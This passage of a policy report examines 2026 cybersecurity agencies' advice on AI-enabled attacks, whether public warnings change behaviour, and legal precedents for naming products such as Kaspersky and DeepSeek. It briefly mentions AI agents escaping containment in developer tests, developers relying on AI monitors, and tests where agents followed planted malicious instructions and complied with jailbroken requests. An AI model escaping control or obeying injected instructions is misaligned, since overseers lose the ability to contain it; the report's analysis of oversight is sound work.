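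Three of the recommendations concern oversight and decision-making. Developers should let independent outside auditors assess their controls and monitoring. They should set policies in advance for when to take a model or test offline. Senior executives should be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart work. Developers should also verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume, which would have applied to OpenAI's hasty restart in July.

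The call for outside auditors leaves open who qualifies. According to Johnson, critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not hire established security firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor the models they were testing, because there was too much data for people to review. The agencies recommended testing the controls with both people and AI.

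All ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. But Hoefer reports that only days earlier, the White House's AI task force had insisted that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A developer who read both could reasonably wonder whether reporting was required or recommended.

The intended readership also became less clear within days. On 20 October, NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices and called them particularly important for network defenders. It also described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", a condition the definition does not include. A developer following the NSA's wording might not report an escape that it caught in time, which is one of the events the guidance was meant to reveal.

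### December: contain first, ask later

By late November the agencies were responding to attacks. CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), covered attackers' use of ARTEX and similar agent software. CISA had seen "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It named five of the tools and linked to reports by other agencies, Google and Microsoft. The alert gave readers a good deal of evidence about the method, though "numerous" could mean a dozen incidents or several hundred.

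Like the NCSC six days earlier, CISA stressed that the tools made attackers faster without giving them new techniques. It therefore gave mostly familiar advice, such as reducing exposure to the internet and keeping records where an intruder cannot alter them.

The advice on containment suited the threat better. CISA told organisations to decide in advance who may cut off a system during an attack, and to approve and test the steps beforehand. In many companies, an administrator who wants to disconnect an important server needs a manager's approval first. If the attacker is an AI agent working through the night, the intrusion may spread before the manager responds. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, named advance authorisation as one of the main points. An organisation that follows this advice accepts that its staff will sometimes disconnect a healthy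 system by mistake.

*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI promoted Countershift, its own six-step programme for defenders, on 1 December. The same day, the NCSC published a blog post by Peter Haigh in response to AISI's test of OpenAI's latest models. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies reports, and told organisations to reassess their risk.

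Haigh's post combined a judgement about the threat with a call to action. Unlike with the Five Eyes statement, AISI had published the evidence that same day. The post's advice to patch within hours also gave IT teams a time limit they could measure themselves against, though that limit is hard to meet for a small council with one IT administrator, or for a factory that can install updates only when its machines stop.

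### Who gets the work

These are the year's main statements, with the people whom the agencies chiefly wanted to act:

| Statement | Who is to act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Careful Adoption*, CISA and five partners, May | Organisations that adopt agents | None |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June | Boards and executives | "Now" |
| IMDA, after the July intrusion | Testers of agents, and users and hosts of AI platforms | None |
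| CISA, NSA and FBI, reported by AFCEA, September | American AI companies | "Immediate" |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October | Developers and testers of agents | No date, but containment comes before a restart |
| CISA, 30 November | Network defenders | "Immediately" |
| NCSC, 1 December | All organisations, especially their IT teams | Hours, for patches |

Only two of the seven statements are mainly for the companies that make the models, and one of those, the September advisory, is mostly about protecting the companies' own technology. IMDA divides its advice between testers and everyone else. The other four statements leave nearly all the work to people who use AI or defend against it. In the Five Eyes statement, for example, the agencies address "vendors" directly only in the last sentence, and don't specify what vendors should do.

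Critics of this pattern can cite the agencies' own words. In their 2023 guidelines, CISA, the NCSC and their partners said developers, not users, should take primary responsibility for the security of AI systems, as JD Supra's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* explains. Three years later, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI-driven attacks. The 2023 principle concerned flaws in the AI system itself, so it does not strictly apply to a secure model that is good at breaking into other systems, but the same reasoning does. A developer can add a safeguard once for all its customers, whereas thousands of hospitals and councils must each find the staff to patch faster. The developer also chose to build the model and earns money from it, while many of those at risk have never used it.

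Even the October guidance has drawn a version of this complaint. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies did advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident, but victims benefit only if the developer chooses to follow this advice.

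The agencies can reasonably reply that defenders are the people they can reach. CISA and the NCSC have no general power over AI developers, but administrators already read their advisories and call them after an attack. Safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic would also do little against many current attackers. Martin reported that the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers. A council that fixes an old vulnerability is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

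The two British bodies also divide the work, with AISI advising developers on how they build and test models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent, partly because risks now appear while a model is still in development. But AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" either, so a developer can ignore both bodies without breaking any of their rules.

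The reply is strongest for open-weight models and weaker for models that a developer runs on its own servers. In September, when the American agencies wanted to stop copying, they addressed developers directly and in detail, asking them to look for suspicious accounts and to share information with companies that resell access. Similar checks might also expose the illegal resellers who supply attackers, but in its 30 November alert CISA asked nothing of the companies whose models the attackers were using.

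The US government has not settled how to divide the responsibility. In May, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop. NIST's findings, published on 2 November, list the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

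## Whether public warnings change what people do

Most of the AI statements that cybersecurity agencies issued in 2026 left the work to network defenders, so the value of those statements depends on whether the defenders did it. A warning prevents harm only if people receive it, believe it, understand it and act on it, and if the action then reduces the harm. Even if 80% of the people who reach each of these five steps get through it, only about 33% (0.8⁵) end up safer.

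Researchers have studied this chain most closely for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt traffic. The public learned of the flaw on 7 April 2014. Attackers could use it to read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the private key the site used to prove its identity.

About two and a half weeks later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,501 American adults. The Benton Institute's *Heartbleed's Impact* reports that 64% of internet users had heard of the flaw and 39% had taken steps such as changing a password. Only 29% thought it had put their own information at risk. More people acted than felt personally threatened, probably because changing a password takes only a few minutes. These figures are self-reported, so the real share who acted may be lower.

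Installing the patch stopped the leak, but an attacker who had already copied a website's private key could still impersonate the site. Operators therefore also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that shows the key belongs to the site. Of the machines still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% had the patch within a month. Only about 10% of the popular sites that were vulnerable that day replaced their certificates in the same period. Some operators may have judged the theft of a key too unlikely to justify the trouble. But 14% of those who did replace their certificates acted on the warning without understanding it. They reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

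### When acting is worth the cost

Someone who understands a warning perfectly may still be right to ignore it. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of an attack, *r* is the share of the loss that the action would prevent, *L* is the loss from an attack and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose a break-in would cost a firm $1 million, and the firm could prevent half of that loss by spending $20,000 on faster patching. The threshold is then 20,000 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000,000), so the firm should act if the chance of an attack is above 4%.

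Suppose a warning leads 1,000 such firms to act, and each spends $20,000. If *p* is 6%, each firm avoids an expected loss of $30,000, for a combined expected gain of $10 million. If *p* is 3%, each avoids an expected loss of only $15,000, and together they are $5 million worse off. These totals exclude firms that would have acted without the warning.

An agency rarely knows *p*. If it thinks 3% and 6% are equally likely, the expected gain from warning is $2.5 million, so it should warn. If it could first run a test that showed which figure was right, it would warn only at 6%, and the expected gain would rise to $5 million. The test would be worth up to $2.5 million to these firms, as long as attackers didn't strike while the agency waited for the result. A capability evaluation can narrow the range for *p*, which is a practical reason to give agencies early access to AI models.

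The threshold also depends on the recipient and the advice. It rises to 40% for a small firm with $100,000 to lose, or for a larger one that would have to spend $200,000 to replace an obsolete system. Advice to "all organisations" will therefore be wrong for some of them. But signing up for a free alert service is worthwhile at almost any *p*.

### Writing to half the operators first

Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, academic researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices such as routers, which their owners often could not patch, and a few large blocks of addresses whose registered contacts did not run the machines. That left 212,805 machines and 4,648 email contacts. The researchers split the contacts at random and emailed one half on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and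 linked to instructions.

Within a day, 20.6% of the operators who had received an email had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of those who had not yet been emailed. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. Because the researchers chose at random who was emailed early, this difference of 12.7 percentage points is good evidence that the email led more operators to start patching, about one more for every eight emailed.

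The measure was generous, because operators counted as having begun patching once they had fixed a single machine on the list. More than three-quarters of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those had done some patching after three weeks, so silence was a poor sign of inaction.

Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks, so most administrators, including those in the waiting group, had probably heard the public warning. The experiment therefore measured what a personal notice adds to a public warning. It did not measure the effect of the public warning, because nobody could keep a randomly chosen group from hearing the news.

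### Emails, letters and disconnections

Later experiments with less famous problems mostly got weaker results. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, compared ten such campaigns, including the Heartbleed one. These are some of the others:

| Year | Recipients | Problem | Share that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Network operators | Exposed industrial controls and other openings | Up to 18% |
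| 2016 | Website owners | Flaws in WordPress sites and in scripts that run in the browser | 25.8% and 12.6% |
| 2018 | Website owners | Flaws in WordPress sites and exposed code archives | 17% and 24% |
| 2019 | Customers of an internet provider | Misconfigured home equipment | 75.1% after an email, 86.6% after restricted access |
| 2021 | Website owners | A privacy setting | 33.9% after an email, 76.3% after a letter |
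| 2024 | Operators of servers for connected devices | Misconfigured servers | 2.25% |

These percentages overstate the effect of the notices because they include people who would have fixed the problem anyway. For Heartbleed, about 57% of contacts eventually began patching, but many would have done so without an email. The campaigns also covered different problems and recipients, so the table can't show that letters would work better than emails for a problem such as an exposed industrial controller.

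The results within a single campaign are more informative. In 2021 owners were more than twice as likely to fix the same privacy setting after a letter, which is harder to mistake for spam. In 2019 the provider restricted some customers' internet access until the problem was solved, a method called a "walled garden". This worked better still, but few agencies could do it to a company, and the customers were a selected group that their own provider could reach.

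In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues used an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to study why notices so often fail. They did so because earlier campaigns had helped many operators but left the vast majority of systems unpatched. Notices fail early when addresses are wrong, spam filters catch them or recipients distrust unknown senders. Despite the number of studies on notifications, Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues*, judged the results inconclusive in many areas and noted that the field had no established method.

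It is unclear whether official bodies are better than academics at getting people to act on warnings. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that in earlier campaigns, passing notices through national response teams was ineffective because the teams had too many cases to handle. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a more successful attempt. The researchers wrote to 168 national teams about a flaw in the internet's address system and published statistics that let each team compare itself with the others. After three campaigns, 97.96% of the vulnerable domains and 53.59% of the vulnerable nameservers were fixed. The study had no control group, so some of those repairs might have happened anyway. About 2% of the national teams replied that acting on the flaw was outside their mandate.

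These experiments apply best to an agency that can tell an organisation which of its machines are at risk. The NCSC does this through its free Early Warning service, which more than 13,000 organisations had joined, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Readers of a general statement about AI have to work out for themselves whether they are at risk.

### A list with deadlines

Since November 2021, CISA has published a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using. Federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a deadline, while for others the catalogue is only advice.

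*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) draws on internet scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a security ratings company. Organisations fixed half of the detected cases of flaws listed in CISA's catalogue within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Much of that gap arises because the catalogue contains more severe flaws, which people would fix sooner anyway. Listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity, but organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones. The listed critical flaws may also have attracted more attention for other reasons, such as press coverage.

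Organisations met CISA's deadline for only about 40% of listed flaws. Federal agencies were 63% more likely to meet it than others, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% in time and others 34.2%. These figures suggest that federal agencies' legal duty to meet the deadlines helps, though they still miss many of them. Federal agencies also differ from companies in many other ways, which could explain some of the gap. Evidence on such duties is generally thin, and *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on patching, found little data on what CISA's orders had changed. It also cites an early study in which software makers produced patches faster when an authoritative body disclosed the flaw. If that still holds, part of a warning's benefit may come from a few software makers releasing patches sooner,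 rather than from thousands of readers acting on it.

More recent figures are worse. The telecommunications company Verizon studies breaches every year, and its 2026 report covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that these organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

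The decline came as the workload grew, and it doesn't mean that people had stopped taking the catalogue seriously. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains the figures with data from Qualys, a security company that supplied much of Verizon's evidence. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than ever before, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open, compared with 27% the year before. Some organisations fixed flaws before CISA listed them, closing 63.7 million cases this way. That was 30% more than in 2024 but a smaller share of the total. Qualys sells software for this work and has an interest in showing that people can't keep up by hand, but Verizon's own figures support the same conclusion.

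Administrators received the warning, believed it and knew what to do, but had too much else to fix. Models that find thousands of new flaws will make this overload worse if they also lead to thousands of new warnings.

CISA (2026) responded in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to delay fixing low-risk flaws so that they can fix dangerous ones sooner. CISA cited AI's effect on the speed of attacks as one reason. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, deadlines now range from 3 to 60 days, depending partly on whether attackers can automate the exploit. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines, so it is too early to know whether the new priorities work better than the old ones.

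### A warning without a patch

Readers of CISA's catalogue can usually install a patch for a listed flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared the recorded dates of patches and of exploitation for 455 flaws. The patch came first for 307 of them, typically by about six months, and exploitation came first for 59. The order was unclear for the rest. Most of the exploitation dates are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, so the comparison is little help in determining when attacks began. It does show that by the time a flaw is listed, the fix has typically been available for months. Readers learn from the listing that attackers are using the flaw, which in the decision rule means a higher *p* for that particular repair.

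A warning that "models will soon be stronger" also implies a higher *p*, but for every flaw at once, including those nobody has found. No single patch can fix that, so the reader has to patch everything faster or disconnect systems, which costs far more than one repair and has no obvious end. An administrator can check whether the Heartbleed patch is in place, but a board told to prepare for more capable AI can't tell when it has done enough. The response to CISA's catalogue, where the flaw, the fix and the date are all known, is therefore probably close to the best response a general warning could get.

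Nobody appears to have published a survey of what companies did after the Five Eyes statement of June 2026. The closest test comes from Britain, where ministers wrote in autumn 2025 to the chair and chief executive of every company in the FTSE 350, the index of Britain's largest listed firms. They asked the companies to make cybersecurity a matter for the board, join the Early Warning service and require a basic security certificate from their suppliers. Eight months later, the government launched a voluntary pledge with much the same content. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* counted fewer than 15 of the 350 among the first signatories, or about 4%.

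That is a poor response to a personal letter, but a company can be secure without signing a pledge. Jamie MacColl of the think tank RUSI told The Record that most of these companies probably already met an equivalent standard. Some may have followed the advice without signing anything. An older figure is more encouraging. The UK government's *Top UK firms urged to get a cyber 'health check'* reported that 58% of FTSE 350 firms assessed themselves against official security guidance, a list of ten concrete steps, in 2014, up from 40% a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so the firms may have been reacting to attacks in the news rather than to the government.

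Disbelief does not seem to be the main obstacle to acting on public warnings. Most of the 141 security professionals surveyed at a London trade fair in June 2026 expected systems like Claude Mythos to increase cyber risk, according to Greenberg, in *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk*. A security company ran the survey, and people who attend such fairs are hardly typical. Executives seem worried too. Geller (2026), in *Businesses fear cyberattacks more than anything else*, reports on a study by the insurer Travelers in which cyberattacks were companies' greatest fear, yet many companies were still not preparing thoroughly. Another statement that the danger is serious would only repeat what those companies already believe. They may need a budget, a deadline or a short list of what to do first.

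Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that developers and testers report dangerous capabilities to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to groups of defenders with prepared responses. The proposal concerns models that developers use internally, and nobody has tried it. But it would give defenders something specific to do, which general warnings often don't.

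Drug-safety warnings can also have effects that the agency issuing them did not intend. In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents. Doctors prescribed fewer of the drugs to young people, but prescriptions to adults, whom the warning did not cover, also fell below their earlier trend. The agency had also asked doctors to monitor young patients more closely, and studies found little sign that they did. Researchers still disagree about whether leaving more depression untreated did more harm than the warning prevented.

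Doctors could easily respond to the warning by not prescribing the drug. A hospital that reads an alarming statement about AI could similarly ban AI tools, but that would not stop attackers from using them. Drug regulators can also track prescriptions nationwide and see within months what effect a warning had, while cybersecurity agencies have no comparable record of what companies change.

### False alarms

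If an agency issues a warning when *p* is really 3%, the 1,000 firms in the earlier example lose $5 million. Suppose 40% of them ignore the next warning, when *p* is 6%. Only 600 firms then act, and they gain $6 million instead of $10 million. The false alarm has therefore cost $9 million, including $4 million from lost trust. If half the firms ignored the second warning, it would gain $5 million, just enough to offset the loss from the first.

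A sound warning can look like a false alarm too. At *p* = 6%, about 940 of the 1,000 firms will not be attacked, and each will have spent $20,000 with no visible benefit. An agency can explain this beforehand by giving the probability of an attack and the period it covers, and can publish afterwards how many attacks took place. Without this information, firms will judge the warning by what happened to them.

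From 2002 to 2011, the United States had a permanent public warning, the Homeland Security Advisory System, which rated the threat of terrorism on a scale of five colours from green to red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and the level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended. Travellers could not do much with a colour that hardly changed, and officials seldom explained publicly why they had chosen it. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend actions and expire on a set date.

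The colour-coded warnings are a closer parallel to general warnings about AI than Heartbleed is, because there was no patch and the public could not check the evidence. But the system was not run as an experiment, so nobody can say how many people would have been more alert under a better one, or whether the colours prevented an attack. Company boards also have more means to act than airline passengers do. Agencies could still easily copy the expiry date. An agency that expects a change within months could say when it will review the forecast, and then withdraw or renew it.

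Organisations may leave systems unpatched because they have stopped trusting warnings or because they lack time, and the two causes are easy to confuse. CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have used, so few of its entries are false alarms in the usual sense, yet the share that organisations fixed still fell in 2025. An agency that blamed disbelief might use stronger language, which would not help an administrator who already has more urgent repairs than time to make them.

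### Telling attackers as well

A public warning also reaches attackers, and the harm they do with it can outweigh its benefits. Suppose 10,000 firms receive the warning from the earlier example and only 1,000 act on it. If the publicity raises the risk to the other 9,000 by a tenth of a percentage point, their expected losses rise by $9 million, which almost cancels the $10 million gain.

Some evidence supports the concern. After Heartbleed became public, researchers searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attempts to exploit the flaw before the announcement. The first came about 21 and a half hours after it, and by the end of the month they had counted 5,948. But about two-thirds came from a single service that let people check whether a site was vulnerable, so much of the activity was probably defensive.

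How much a warning helps attackers depends on what it adds to their knowledge. Attackers are already exploiting the flaws in CISA's catalogue, although others may learn of them there. Skilled attackers can often work out a flaw from its patch anyway. Criminals learn little from a statement that models are getting better at hacking beyond what developers have already announced. The concern about helping attackers is strongest when a warning describes a new method in detail and defenders have no remedy. An agency can usually reduce that risk by informing the manufacturer first and leaving out the details until a fix exists, though silence becomes harder to justify once attacks have begun.

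### Free advertising

Agencies may also end up promoting the products they warn about. When the heads of several intelligence and security bodies describe AI as powerful enough to transform cyberattacks, companies that sell it get an endorsement they could not buy. Leaving out company names does not prevent this. The Five Eyes statement named no AI company, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) noted, but NTD, Cybersecurity Dive and Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* all mentioned Anthropic's models. Computer Weekly reports that the statement also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, so it recommended the type of product these companies sell.

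Security companies can also profit. Abbasi concludes from the patching data that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. Several small consultancies that signed the British pledge offer services that fit its requirements, according to The Record.

None of this makes the warnings false, and if agencies said nothing, the developers' claims would be the only account of what their models can do. An agency can reduce the promotional effect by reporting failures, costs and test conditions along with successes, as AISI did for Zero Energy, its simulated company network. These details also help a network operator estimate *p*. Agencies can also recommend measures that don't require a purchase first, such as disconnecting a server that doesn't need to be online.

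## Naming a company or product in a warning

The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 told boards that frontier AI would soon transform cyberattacks, but it would not have helped a hospital choose between two AI agents. A warning that names a product helps buyers choose, but it can also ruin the seller within weeks, long before a court or an independent laboratory has tested the agency's reasons. Both happened after Germany's BSI warned against the Russian software company Kaspersky. That case is the main precedent for naming an AI product on incomplete evidence.

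### The warning against Kaspersky

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), the company probably had around 10% of the market, and the BSI offered no proof of a concrete threat from Kaspersky's products.

The BSI argued that users must be able to trust the maker of their antivirus software, because the software can have deep access to their computers. In wartime, a Russian maker might attack its customers by choice, or the Russian state might force it to. Hackers might also spy on the company, or use its software to attack customers without its knowledge. The agency stressed that the warning was not a ban. It told companies to assess their own situation and plan any change carefully, because switching off the software without a substitute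 could leave them defenceless.

The Kaspersky warning was an unusual use of the power. BSI's *Warnings concerning vulnerabilities in information technology products and services* explains that the agency typically issues such warnings when a vulnerability has come to light and the manufacturer has done too little about it. The manufacturer can then end the matter with a patch. Kaspersky had no such remedy, because the warning concerned its being a Russian company, which it could not easily change.

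Section 7 of the old BSI Act, the law at the time, allowed a product to be named only if it had a "security gap" and there were "sufficient indications" that it endangered IT security. Mohr Siebeck's *Informales Verwaltungshandeln* (2026), a law-school exercise modelled on the case, gives the statutory definition of a security gap: a property of a program that outsiders can exploit to enter other people's systems against the owner's will, or to influence how those systems work.

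### What the courts required

Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked the administrative court in Cologne on 21 March 2022 to order the BSI to stop issuing the warning and withdraw it. The court refused on 1 April. It reasoned that antivirus software meets the definition of a security gap because of its far-reaching permissions, and that nobody could sufficiently rule out Russian developers abusing those permissions, willingly or under pressure. Kaspersky pointed to its data centres in Switzerland and its offers to let outsiders inspect its code. The judges thought it was practically impossible to continuously inspect such complex and frequently updated software.

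The higher administrative court in Münster dismissed the company's appeal on 28 April. On the first condition, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*, the court reasoned that virus protection programs have security gaps because of how they work, and that every manufacturer had seen incidents in which such programs blocked systems or sent data to the manufacturer unnoticed. On the second, the court accepted that the BSI had sufficient knowledge of the security situation to support its view of Russia's conduct and threats. It also found the warning restrained, proportionate and not politically motivated, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*.

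The courts therefore did not require proof of a flaw specific to Kaspersky. Every antivirus program on the market would have met the first condition, so only the second distinguished Kaspersky, and the evidence for it was mostly about Russia. Mohr Siebeck cites the Münster court's standard, which covers all circumstances an agency can establish with reasonable effort, including intelligence and technical findings. The exercise concludes in the agency's favor but calls the opposite answer defensible, since a company that works with a state is not necessarily controlled by it.

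These were urgent proceedings, in which judges make only a summary review. In June 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected Kaspersky's complaint as inadmissible because the company had not gone through a full trial. The court's order, Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022), stresses that the main case remained undecided and the facts about the software's security still needed examination. Kaspersky had also failed to show irreparable harm. Its figures for lost sales differed considerably from those it had given the lower courts for the same date.

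By early 2026 Kaspersky had still not brought a main case in Cologne. heise online's *Kaspersky* reports that the company was instead lobbying members of parliament, arguing that the BSI's own documents showed no sign of danger. The BSI had recently reviewed the warning and kept it, saying its reasons had not changed. Suspicions of a political motive had persisted for four years, but no one had substantiated them.

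Kaspersky's business in Germany had meanwhile shrunk by around 80%, and its office there had gone from roughly 100 employees to about 60, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026), citing Der Spiegel. The war must account for some of that loss. Kaspersky told the Constitutional Court that its sales had started to fall before the warning, but that marketing had made up for the decline.

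German officials also had to explain why they named Kaspersky and not Protelion, the German subsidiary of another Russian security company. In an answer that the Bundestag published, the government said there had been no need to examine Protelion's product more deeply, partly because the BSI knew of no plans to use it in the federal administration. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it means that an agency may name a large company and not a smaller rival that carries the same risk.

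### The American route of 2017

The US government had already ordered its own agencies to remove Kaspersky products. On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which gave federal civilian agencies 30 days to find the products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal, and required them to begin removal after 90 days. The department's reasons were much like the BSI's later ones: the software's deep access, ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help.

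The department let Kaspersky respond in writing, but only after announcing the directive. The company responded in November, and the department confirmed its decision in December. Days later Congress wrote a broader ban on federal use into the annual defence act.

Kaspersky challenged both measures and lost. In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the statute was not a bill of attainder, a law punishing a named person without trial, which the US constitution forbids. The judges saw it as a preventive measure to protect government networks. They did not decide whether the directive was sound. Kaspersky had no standing to challenge it, because the statute would keep the company out of government even if the directive were overturned.

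The directive cost Kaspersky little in direct sales. The company valued its federal licences at less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its American subsidiary's sales in the country. Kaspersky complained about the harm to its reputation, because other customers could read the directive too. A directive is easier to defend than a public warning because the government is only choosing what runs on its own computers, but private buyers may not notice the difference. The Commerce Department did not close the wider American market to Kaspersky's antivirus products until 2024.

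Courts in two countries upheld the measures against Kaspersky or left them in place, and no full trial in either country examined how dangerous the software was.

### A stricter rule for consumer products

American law is more protective of the makers of cribs and lawnmowers. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must normally take these steps before it publishes information that would let the public identify a manufacturer:

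1. It sends the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days ahead and invites comments.
2. It takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, and that disclosing it is fair in the circumstances and reasonably related to the purposes of the act.
3. If the manufacturer disputes the accuracy and the Commission wants to publish anyway, it gives at least five days' further notice, and the manufacturer can ask a court to stop it.

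The Commission can shorten these periods if public health and safety require it, and there are exceptions for imminent hazards. If it publishes something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must publish a retraction in an equivalent manner.

These protections can lead to deaths. On 5 April 2019 the Commission and Fisher-Price issued an alert about the company's Rock 'n Play infant sleeper that mentioned ten deaths. Three days later the magazine Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, using data that the Commission had mistakenly sent it with the manufacturers' names included. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers that week. Parents had not learned the sleeper's name sooner partly because the law made it hard to disclose.

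Section 6(b) would probably not have stopped a warning like the BSI's. The rule concerns the accuracy of what the agency publishes, and "the Russian state could force this company to help it" can be accurate even if the state never does. The BSI would have had to properly hear Kaspersky's side first and word each claim in a way it could defend. A two-week delay might have been tolerable for that kind of risk, but it would be dangerous if attackers were already using the product.

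### Publicity as a penalty

The legal scholar Ernest Gellhorn argued in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973) that an agency can do a company more damage with a press release than with a fine, even though it has to prove its case to impose the fine and needs no hearing to issue the release. The classic example is the US health secretary's announcement in November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Sales collapsed, although most of the crop was clean, and the government later compensated growers.

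After Gellhorn's study, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies adopt public standards for adverse publicity, give notice where practicable and correct their errors. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011), Nathan Cortez found that few had followed this advice. Courts had given companies little help, partly because a press release usually has no legal effect for a judge to overturn. The internet had also made accusations spread faster and harder to erase.

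Later research has also strengthened the case for publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases that the US workplace safety agency issued when a penalty exceeded a set amount. Johnson compared the neighbours of workplaces penalised just above and just below the cut-off, and estimated that one press release improved compliance among neighbouring firms as much as 210 additional inspections would. However, the agency had already inspected the workplaces it named, so the result is limited evidence about naming a company on suspicion.

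German courts have tried to separate warning from punishment. In 2021 the Münster court considered a case in which a telecoms regulator had named a company in a press release about a fine. It ruled that a power to avert danger could not justify publicity as an extra sanction (Website Boosting, 2022). A year later the same court upheld the Kaspersky warning, finding that its sole purpose was to reduce the risk of attacks. The distinction depends on the agency's purpose, and a seller may lose most of its customers even when the agency does not intend to punish it.

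### AI products that officials have named

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has drawn the most official warnings of any AI product, mostly over its handling of data and its Chinese origin. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind it to stop processing Italians' data, after they replied that European law did not apply to them. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices a few days later. Its home affairs minister called the approach "country-agnostic", but the government did not publish the assessment behind the ban, so outsiders could not check that claim.

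The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, came closest to the Kaspersky precedent when it issued a warning about DeepSeek in July 2025. It cited weak protection of user data, the amount of data DeepSeek collected, and Chinese laws that oblige companies to cooperate with the state. Organisations covered by Czech cybersecurity law must take such a warning into account. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if people could inspect them and ran them on their own machines without contact with the company's servers. The exemption fits the evidence, because a model run this way sends no user data to DeepSeek.

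In September 2025, the US centre then called CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models that raised the issue of insecure design. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as agents using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek or anyone else could try to repeat these tests, which nobody could do with the BSI's assessment of Russian intentions. But the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which is an awkward judge of DeepSeek because it promotes American companies. Its secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates.

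Officials have also named OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email and files. In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies exposed users to attack. It told users to check what was reachable from the internet and to tighten access, but did not tell them to stop using it. The Dutch data protection authority went further that month and advised against using OpenClaw on systems with sensitive data.

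Agencies have handled warnings about capability differently. New Zealand's NCSC named Claude Mythos Preview and AISI named GPT-6.2 Astra to tell defenders what had become possible. Neither told customers to avoid the model, which would have been odd advice. Avoiding DeepSeek's service keeps a company's data away from DeepSeek, but avoiding a model that is good at hacking does not stop attackers from using it.

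### Would the Kaspersky test cover an unmeasured model?

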